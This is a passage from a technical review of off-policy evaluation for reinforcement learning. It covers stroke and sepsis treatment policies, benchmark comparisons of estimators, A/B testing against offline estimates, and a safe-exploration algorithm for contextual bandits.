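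A perfect evaluation would give the same difference between the two policies with or without this adjustment, because the prediction is fixed before treatment starts and subtracting it lowers both true values by the same amount. A large shift in the estimated difference therefore suggests that the value function counts differences in prognosis as effects of treatment. The shift isn't conclusive here, because the adjusted reward also dropped the penalty for death and the bonus for a very good recovery, and each reward produced a different learned policy.

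A second comparison avoids the first of these complications. It used the 35,744 patients with a disability score after one year. The two final rewards differed only in whether Rhee subtracted the average score or each patient's predicted score. The estimated gain was 0.0133 with the average score and −0.0004 with the predicted score.

The adjustment can also remove part of a real effect. If drug A in the example truly added ten percentage points, always giving it would raise recovery by five points, since doctors already give it to half of the patients. The adjusted reward would show a gain of only 3.2 points. The prediction model isn't told who received A, but severity partly predicts this, so the model's predictions include some of A's benefit, which the adjustment then removes. Rhee estimates that the adjustment removed at most 27% of any real effect in the stroke data, assuming that the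 effect is the same for everyone. Correcting for a 27% loss would raise the estimate from 0.0033 to about 0.0045, which is still very small.

The usual sensitivity check did not reveal the problem. Rhee used the E-value, which measures how strongly an unrecorded factor would have to be associated with both treatment and outcome to explain away a result. The E-value for the gain of 0.0101 was 18.37, which would normally suggest a very robust finding. But the E-value covers only unrecorded factors, whereas severity was in the records and distorted the result through the outcome used as the reward.

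Rhee's method of computing the E-value also made the result look stronger than it was. The formula needs a risk ratio, which Rhee obtained by dividing the gain by its standard error and exponentiating. This E-value therefore depends on the estimate's precision as well as the size of the effect, and other reasonable choices of standard error gave E-values of 36 and 302. The standard conversion for continuous outcomes, applied to a difference of 0.06 on a scale with a standard deviation of 1.7, gives an E-value of about 1.2. By that measure, even weak confounding could explain the gain.

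The p-values call for caution too, because they come from 15 evaluations that reuse the same patients in different splits and so aren't independent. Rhee also tried 14 rewards, and the gain of 0.0069 would not be significant after a correction for that number.

The study covers one registry of specialist hospitals that mostly followed guidelines, which left little room for improvement. It includes only two decisions per patient, and 98.3% of the recorded features were essentially the same at both. Rhee presents the adjustment as a diagnostic test, not an estimate of the treatments' causal effects. The results therefore show that a statistically significant gain can depend on how the analyst defines the reward, but they don't rule out better stroke policies.

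### What four-hour steps hide

How researchers summarise a patient's history can also change the result. Blood pressure can fall and recover within minutes, but many sepsis studies record one summary for every four hours. Jeter and colleagues describe a patient whose blood pressure plummets, who receives a vasopressor and who recovers, all within one four-hour period. The summary may show normal pressure together with a vasopressor, and an agent could learn that patients with normal pressure need the drug.

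Pei and colleagues avoid part of this problem by pairing each state with the treatment given over the following four hours, so the state can't include the drug's effect. But if a crisis during those four hours prompted the treatment, the state leaves out the cause of the doctor's decision, even though the monitor recorded it.

Shorter steps would keep more of this information. Komorowski and colleagues describe four hours as a compromise between the available data and the ability to model sudden changes. Shorter steps also mean more decisions, which makes importance sampling harder. A 72-hour record has 18 four-hour steps or 72 one-hour steps. If a policy agreed with the doctors 90% of the time, independently at each step, 15% of the records would match throughout with four-hour steps and only 0.05% with one-hour steps. Treatment often stays the same from one hour to the next, so the actual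 drop in matching records would be smaller.

In *What a Data Release Must Preserve for Off-Policy Evaluation*, Lee, Zou and Kosorok (2026) study records that merge different histories. For a single decision with known action probabilities, they prove that a policy's value can be recovered from these records, whatever the outcomes, if and only if each action has the same importance weight for every history that shares a record. Otherwise, the value can remain uncertain no matter how many patients the log contains.

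Suppose summarized patient records show "normal blood pressure" both for patients whose pressure stayed steady and for those whose pressure fell and recovered, and each group contains half of the patients. Doctors give a drug at random to half of each group, and 60% of patients recover whether or not they receive it. A new policy would give the drug only to patients whose pressure had fallen. Because the records merge the two groups, they are consistent with any recovery rate from 20% to 100% under this policy. At 100%, the drug helps only the patients who would get it under the new policy, and at 20%, it helps only those who would not.

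One remedy is to add a label to the summary, such as whether the pressure fell below a threshold during the step. Lee and colleagues give a method for choosing such labels. In 24 tasks built from video recommendation data, labels with up to 64 categories reduced the average width of the range of possible values by a median of 93%. The researchers chose the labels for particular policies, so a label that makes one comparison possible may not help with another.

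None of this shows how large the error is in the sepsis studies. Jeter and colleagues used one-hour steps, but they also used different patients, so their results can't isolate the effect of step length. A clean test would vary only the step length, using the same patients and algorithm.

A related experiment suggests the effect could be large. Gottesman and colleagues sorted patients into 100 clusters, learned a policy, and repeated the process four times from different random starting points. The new policies recommended the same treatment as the first one only 26% of the time. With 200 clusters, agreement fell to 14%.

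### From retrospective estimate to trial

Zhao (2026), in *The Evidence Ladder for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare*, proposes six stages of evidence:

1. Clinicians check that the states, actions, time steps and reward make medical sense.
2. Analysts check whether the records can support the comparison, looking at coverage, hidden causes and missing data.
3. They estimate the policy's value with several methods and report the uncertainty, the effective sample size and simple baselines.
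4. They test whether the result survives different rewards, patient groups, assumptions about hidden causes and changes in practice.
5. A hospital tests the policy on new patients.
6. After adoption, the hospital keeps monitoring results and is ready to withdraw the policy.

The AI Clinician and the language-model policy both produced favourable estimates at the third stage, but the language-model policy's small effective sample size suggests an unsolved problem at the second stage. The stroke policy failed at the fourth stage. Zhao treats a good retrospective estimate as an early result that can justify further work. Describing such an estimate as an improvement in care is misleading.

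One step in the fifth stage is a silent deployment, in which the system runs on live data but doctors don't see its advice. This can expose practical faults before they affect anyone. The AI Clinician, for example, learned from some laboratory results that doctors would not yet have had when they made their decisions. A silent deployment would show whether the system can work without those results, but not whether its advice helps patients, because nobody acts on it.

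Next, doctors see the advice and may accept, change, delay or ignore it, so the hospital is now testing the combined decisions of doctors and software. *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate* examined this stage for a model based on the AI Clinician. It measured whether doctors accepted the advice, but doctors can accept bad advice as well as good. Only a trial that randomly chooses which patients' doctors receive the advice can show whether it improves survival.

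According to Zhao's review of work up to 2025, most studies in the field are retrospective and prospective evaluations are scarce. Randomised tests are more common for health apps. Researchers on the HeartSteps project, for instance, helped develop trials that repeatedly randomise which prompts a person receives. Such trials often measure short-term behaviour rather than lasting health. Many of the policies also learn from live responses, so the trials don't show whether an estimate from old records was right.

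A trial can be smaller when the claimed benefit is larger. The AI Clinician's estimated value implied a fall in mortality from 16.4% to about 8%, and a trial with about 440 patients would have an 80% chance of detecting a fall that large at the usual 5% significance level. The language-model policy's doubly robust estimate implied a fall from 15% to 2%, which would need only about 140 patients. Detecting a more plausible fall from 15% to 13% would take about 9,400 patients, and detecting the stroke policy's largest apparent gain would take about 25,000. If doctors followed the advice only half the time, the benefit would roughly halve, and each trial would need about four times as many patients.

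## Offline estimates compared with true performance

Researchers can't tell from patient records whether an offline estimate was right, because nobody ran the new policy on those patients. In a simulator or a live test, they can run the new policy and compare its actual returns with the estimate from the baseline's log. They can then check whether the estimate is accurate, whether the estimates rank several policies correctly, and whether 95% intervals contain the true value 95% of the time.

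An offline evaluation method can do well on one of accuracy, ranking and interval coverage but badly on another. Suppose two policies have true values of 0.60 and 0.51. Estimates of 0.80 and 0.71 are both too high by 0.20 but rank the policies correctly. Estimates of 0.55 and 0.56 are each off by only 0.05 but rank them wrongly. For the first policy, an interval from 0.54 to 0.56 is narrow but misses the true value, while a wider one from 0.55 to 1 contains it.

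### How accurate the estimates are

Voloshin, Le and colleagues (2019), in *Empirical Study of Off-Policy Policy Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning*, tested 33 estimators in eight simulated environments, ranging from small graphs to Enduro, an Atari driving game with 1,000-step episodes. They ran each new policy 10,000 times to find its true value and repeated each experiment ten times. No estimator was consistently best. MAGIC, built on fitted Q-evaluation, came within 10% of the best result in 30% of the test conditions, and fitted Q-evaluation alone did so in 24%. Per-decision weighted importance sampling, which tended to be the best of the pure weighting methods, did so in 5%. In their own, narrower set of simulations, Thomas and Brunskill had found that MAGIC's errors were often orders of magnitude smaller than those of earlier estimators.

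The study also compared episode length, the source of the curse of horizon, with policy difference as causes of error. The largest possible weight grows with both the length of the episodes and the difference between the two policies at each step. When Voloshin and colleagues raised it by the same amount in each way, longer episodes made the error about ten times as large, while a greater difference between the policies made it about a hundred times as large. Offline estimates can therefore still be useful on a long task if the new policy stays close to the baseline, but a large difference between the policies can make even a short task hard to evaluate.

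On Enduro, no direct method convincingly beat the crude guess that the new policy would earn the baseline's average return. In a small task where the recorded state left out important information, estimators that combine weights with a value function did much better than direct methods. This is consistent with the earlier example of a treatment that fails when repeated.

*Benchmarks for Deep Off-Policy Evaluation* (Fu, Norouzi and colleagues, 2021) uses harder control problems, mostly simulated robots with continuous movements. Each task has between 10 and 96 policies to evaluate, and the researchers ran each policy at least 1,000 times to find its value. The benchmark doesn't supply the baseline's action probabilities, so the weighting methods had to estimate them. Many firms and hospitals also lack these probabilities, but the results are a poor guide to how weighting performs when software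 has recorded them exactly.

The data for the first group of nine tasks is favourable because the logs cover the environment well and the new policies were learned from those same logs. The best policies earned roughly 40 to 180, depending on the task. The median error was 9.7 for a learned model that predicts the parts of the next state one after another, 30 for a simpler learned model, 44 for importance sampling, and 13 and 28 for two versions of fitted Q-evaluation. Voloshin and colleagues had found learned models to be among the worst direct methods in complex tasks, so how an analyst builds the model or value function seems to matter as much as which of the two they choose.

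An analyst with only a log has no true values to use in choosing an estimator's settings. Fu and colleagues tuned one of their estimators against the true values of one task, then kept those settings for the other tasks. Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) wrote in *Model Selection for Off-policy Evaluation* that tuning estimators from logs alone was still under-investigated.

*When Can You Trust Offline Evaluation of Equal-Cost Top-k Allocation?* (Li, 2026), a more recent benchmark, isolates the damage that unknown action probabilities do to offline estimates. It considers single decisions, such as which 20% of customers should get an offer. Two of its five datasets are marketing trials in which recipients were chosen at random. Li kept only some of the trial records, chosen to resemble the log of a selective baseline, and used the randomised records to estimate what the new rule would really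 have earned. Other datasets have simulated outcomes, so the new rule's true performance is known exactly.

Importance sampling failed the accuracy criterion in 6.3% of the settings with the exact probabilities and in 37% to 63% with estimated probabilities, depending on the model. This was the largest deterioration in the benchmark, even though no weight could exceed 50. Doubly robust estimates barely changed when the probabilities were estimated.

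A poor probability model also made effective sample size a misleading warning sign. When a setting where importance sampling failed was compared with one where it didn't, the failed setting had the lower effective sample size about 85% of the time with exact probabilities, but only 5% of the time with the worst probability model. Under that model, the higher effective sample size usually belonged to the setting that failed. One possible reason is that a crude model predicts similar probabilities for everyone, which makes the weights look even when the correct ones are not.

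Li also measured the bias from learning and evaluating a policy on the same data. Keeping the evaluation data out of training reduced this bias by 58% to 92% across eight simulated settings. The common practice of separating the data only when fitting the value function made the estimates even more optimistic than no separation. This supports the data split in High Confidence Policy Improvement, though seven of the eight settings used the same group of people with different simulated outcomes.

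### Whether the ranking is right

Estimates only need to rank policies correctly to be useful for choosing among them. Researchers often measure this with rank correlation, which is 1 if the estimated order matches the true order, about 0 if the two orders are unrelated, and −1 if the estimated order is reversed.

Tang and Wiens (2021), in *Model Selection for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, compared estimators for choosing among learned treatment policies, since a hospital often can't try each candidate on patients. Fitted Q-evaluation ranked the policies most accurately but required a lot of computation.

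Offline evaluation is much more reliable when the candidate policies stay close to the logs. *Hyperparameter Selection for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Paine, Paduraru and colleagues, 2020) compared policies from three learning algorithms. For the two that keep the policy close to the baseline, the rankings from a separate evaluation step had a correlation above 0.9 with true performance on most tasks. For the third, which doesn't, the correlation was lower, and quite low on the hardest group of tasks. The separate evaluation also ranked policies better than the learners' own value estimates did. Those estimates are prone to the winner's curse because a learner searches for the actions with the highest estimates, whereas a separate evaluation takes the policy as fixed.

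Fu and colleagues' benchmark also shows how much closeness to the logs matters. They report a rank correlation of 0.69 for the favourable tasks and 0.25 for a second group, where the logs are narrower and the candidate policies were trained separately. The best median for any estimator in this second group was 0.26. For one simulated running robot, fitted Q-evaluation had a rank correlation of 0.78 with an expert's log and −0.11 with a random policy's log. Most of these tasks have only 11 policies, so a single correlation is often uncertain by 0.3 or more. The low medians are more reliable because they cover dozens of logs.

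An estimator's average error is a poor guide to how well it will choose a policy. In a task where a robot hand moves a ball, with logs from an expert, fitted Q-evaluation ranked the worst policy in the set first. Importance sampling had a larger average error, but the policy it chose fell short of the best by only 18% of the gap between the best and worst policies. In another task, where a robot arm inserts a ball, the best learned model had an average error of 17 and a rank correlation of −0.33, while a method that estimates state weights had an error of 79 and a correlation of 0.61.

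The best learned model gave all the policies similar values when it ranked them badly, whereas one version of fitted Q-evaluation greatly overestimated poor policies when it did badly. Overestimating poor policies is far more dangerous for someone deciding whether to replace a working baseline.

*Trajectory World Models for Heterogeneous Environments* (2025) reports that a 2024 method based on a different kind of environment model significantly outperformed earlier ones on this benchmark. Even with better scores, the evaluation still depends on the log, because it has to extrapolate when the new policies take actions or reach states that the baseline didn't.

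Some researchers argue that ranking policies is the more realistic goal when data are scarce. In *Offline Policy Comparison under Limited Historical Agent-Environment Interactions*, Dereventsov, Daws and Webster (2021) note that bias doesn't harm a comparison if it affects all the policies in the same way. Their estimator uses a reward model instead of importance weights, and they prove that it compares two policies correctly with high probability. The proof assumes that the log represents all actions equally, which a careful baseline's log does not. Bias can then favor some policies over others, as in the sepsis studies, where a policy of withholding treatment gained far more from it than the policies it was compared with.

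A correct ranking also doesn't show that any candidate is safe, because the best of 11 may still be worse than the baseline. An analyst can include the baseline in the ranking, but its value is much easier to estimate than the others because the log consists of its own results. A bias that raises the estimates for all the new policies equally could therefore put them all above the baseline without changing their order.

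### Logs against live tests

An A/B test assigns people at random to the old or the new policy and compares the average results. It needs no importance weights, and random assignment keeps hidden causes from biasing the comparison, so firms base the final decision on it and use offline estimates mainly to choose which policies to test. Saito and colleagues' ZOZOTOWN data allow a direct check of offline estimates because the site ran more than one policy. An analyst can predict one policy's click rate from another policy's log and compare the prediction with the actual rate. The log also contains the exact action probabilities, and each recommendation is treated as a single decision, so the weights don't multiply. Even a perfect match would therefore be weak evidence that offline estimates are accurate for a treatment that lasts for days.

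For single decisions, an offline comparison can sometimes identify the better policy more reliably than a live one. *A More Accurate Algorithm Comparison through A/B Testing using Offline Evaluation Methods* (Konishi, Ushiku and Saito, 2026) simulated two recommendation policies and repeated the comparison 10,000 times. At one level of similarity between the policies, comparing the two averages from an A/B test picked the worse policy in 27.49% of trials. Importance sampling on the old policy's log alone picked it in 9.05%, although its estimate of the new policy's value was less precise.

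The reason is that the variance of a difference depends on how the two errors are related:

$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat J_A - \hat J_B) = \mathrm{Var}(\hat J_A) + \mathrm{Var}(\hat J_B) - 2\,\mathrm{Cov}(\hat J_A, \hat J_B).$$

An A/B test estimates the two policies' performance from different groups of people, so the covariance between the estimates is zero. An offline comparison uses the same people for both estimates. If that group happens to have unusually good outcomes, both estimates rise, and much of the error cancels in the difference. In 20.26% of the trials, the A/B test chose the worse policy after overestimating it and underestimating the better one. The offline comparison made this kind of mistake in 3.39% of the trials.

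The two-action example shows when to expect this. The baseline takes the alternative action 10% of the time. The table uses a normal approximation to compare 1,000 logged episodes with an A/B test of 1,000 people per group.

| How often the new policy takes the alternative | True gain | Worse policy chosen, offline | Worse policy chosen, A/B test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.01 | 11% | 33% |
| 50% | 0.04 | 11% | 4% |
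| 100% | 0.09 | 11% | under 0.01% |

As the two policies become more different, the gain and the noise in the offline estimate grow together, so the error rate stays the same. In an A/B test, the gain grows but the noise hardly changes, so logs compete best with live tests when the change in policy is small. These results assume that the logged actions' probabilities are known and that no hidden factor affected both the actions and the outcomes. If one did, the offline comparison can consistently pick the wrong policy, while random assignment protects the A/B test.

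Konishi and colleagues use this finding to improve the live test. They define an imaginary policy halfway between the two policies being tested, use shared data to estimate how each one differs from it, and combine the two differences. In an A/B test constructed from real video recommendation logs, their method made as few wrong choices as existing methods while using half as much data. *Exploiting Similarities in A/B Testing with Off-Policy Estimation* (2025) also uses the similarity between the tested policies to get more information from a live test, and still calls A/B testing the gold standard.

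### Whether the intervals are honest

The question about intervals has had the least testing of the three, although the safety test depends on it most. Voloshin and colleagues scored estimators only by their error. Fu and colleagues scored them by error, ranking and the quality of the chosen policy, and later work on their benchmark kept those three measures.

Neither design could easily have measured how often the intervals contain the true value. That requires many independent logs from the same baseline, with a new interval computed from each. The ten repetitions in the first study are far too few, because a method whose 95% intervals contain the true value only 80% of the time still has an 11% chance of being right all ten times. A researcher needs about 220 logs to have a 90% chance of detecting that the real figure is 90% instead of 95%. Fu and colleagues ran each estimator three times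 on one fixed log, which shows how much the estimates vary with training but not how much they would change with other data.

The direct measurements come from smaller experiments. In one, the cliff-walking task described earlier, a model-based bootstrap's 95% intervals missed the true value far too often when the log was short. Thomas and Brunskill note that bounds with a strict proof often need impractical amounts of data, so analysts use approximate ones instead. Someone needs to measure the error rates of these approximate bounds in tasks as complicated as the ones where people want to use them.

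For a safety test, the evaluation should also count intervals that lie entirely above the true value separately from those that lie entirely below it. An interval that is too high can lead the analyst to replace the baseline with a worse policy, while one that is too low can only lead them to keep the baseline. Two methods with the same 95% overall coverage could therefore differ greatly in safety.

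It is hard to check offline intervals with live tests, because each new policy gives only one interval to check and the A/B test measures the policy's true value with noise. A firm would need hundreds of past launches, and it normally tests only the policies that looked good offline. Policies whose offline estimates were too high are over-represented among those, so the intervals would look less accurate in the firm's records than they are across all candidates. The records would also omit the policies that the firm wrongly discarded.

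### Moving from logs to live use

A team can also let logged evidence decide when a new policy may start collecting live data. Jagerman, Markov and de Rijke (2020), in *Safe Exploration for Optimizing Contextual Bandits*, developed such a method for single decisions, called the Safe Exploration Algorithm or SEA. It starts with the baseline in use and a copy of it that will learn. In each round, SEA does the following:

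1. Let the policy in use choose an action, and record the action, its probability and the reward.
2. Update the learning policy, using an importance weight for the new record.
3. From all the data so far, compute an empirical Bernstein lower bound on the learning policy's value and an upper bound on the value of the policy in use.
4. If the lower bound is at least as high as the upper bound, put the current version of the learning policy into use.

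After a switch, the new policy collects the data, so the log begins to cover actions that the baseline rarely took. The learning policy keeps changing and must pass the same test before the next switch.

Comparing two separate bounds is stricter than necessary. In the one-decision example at $\delta = 0.05$, if the estimates equal their true values, SEA's rule needs about 9,500 episodes to replace the baseline with the policy that always takes the alternative. A single bound on the paired difference needs about 6,600, because random variation shared by the two estimates cancels.

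Jagerman and colleagues prove that at any given time, SEA avoids deploying a worse policy with probability at least $1 - 2\delta$, since either bound could fail. They used $\delta = 0.05$, which gives 90%. But the proof treats the learning policy as fixed in advance, whereas SEA trained it on the same records that it uses for the bounds. The 90% also applies to a single moment, not a whole run, and SEA tests after every round, up to a million times in the experiments. Separate test data would deal with the first problem, and a bound that allows repeated tests would deal with the second.

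SEA never deployed a worse policy in experiments on classifying items and ranking search results. The feedback was simulated, and the baselines were learned from 1% or 0.1% of the training data. On a set of handwritten digits with noise-free rewards, SEA had no gain over the baseline after 1,000 rounds, about 1,700 more correct answers after 10,000, and 338,000 more after a million. A version that compared the plain estimates, without confidence bounds, gained about 2,100 after 10,000 rounds and 342,000 after a million, and it also never fell below the baseline. Almost any learned policy improved on baselines this weak, so the experiments can't show whether the bounds would have prevented a bad switch.

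The hardest tests used nearly random search clicks. SEA never switched from the baseline on any of the three datasets. An ordinary algorithm that learned from live users fell below the baseline early on in one dataset, but learned to outperform it in the other two.

SEA moves all users to the new policy at once, so a mistake affects everyone until a later version passes the test. A more cautious team could use the same rule to decide when to give the new policy a small share of users, and could expand that share only after live results confirm the estimate. The live results would also show problems that neither of SEA's bounds can detect, such as a change in the environment since the log began.
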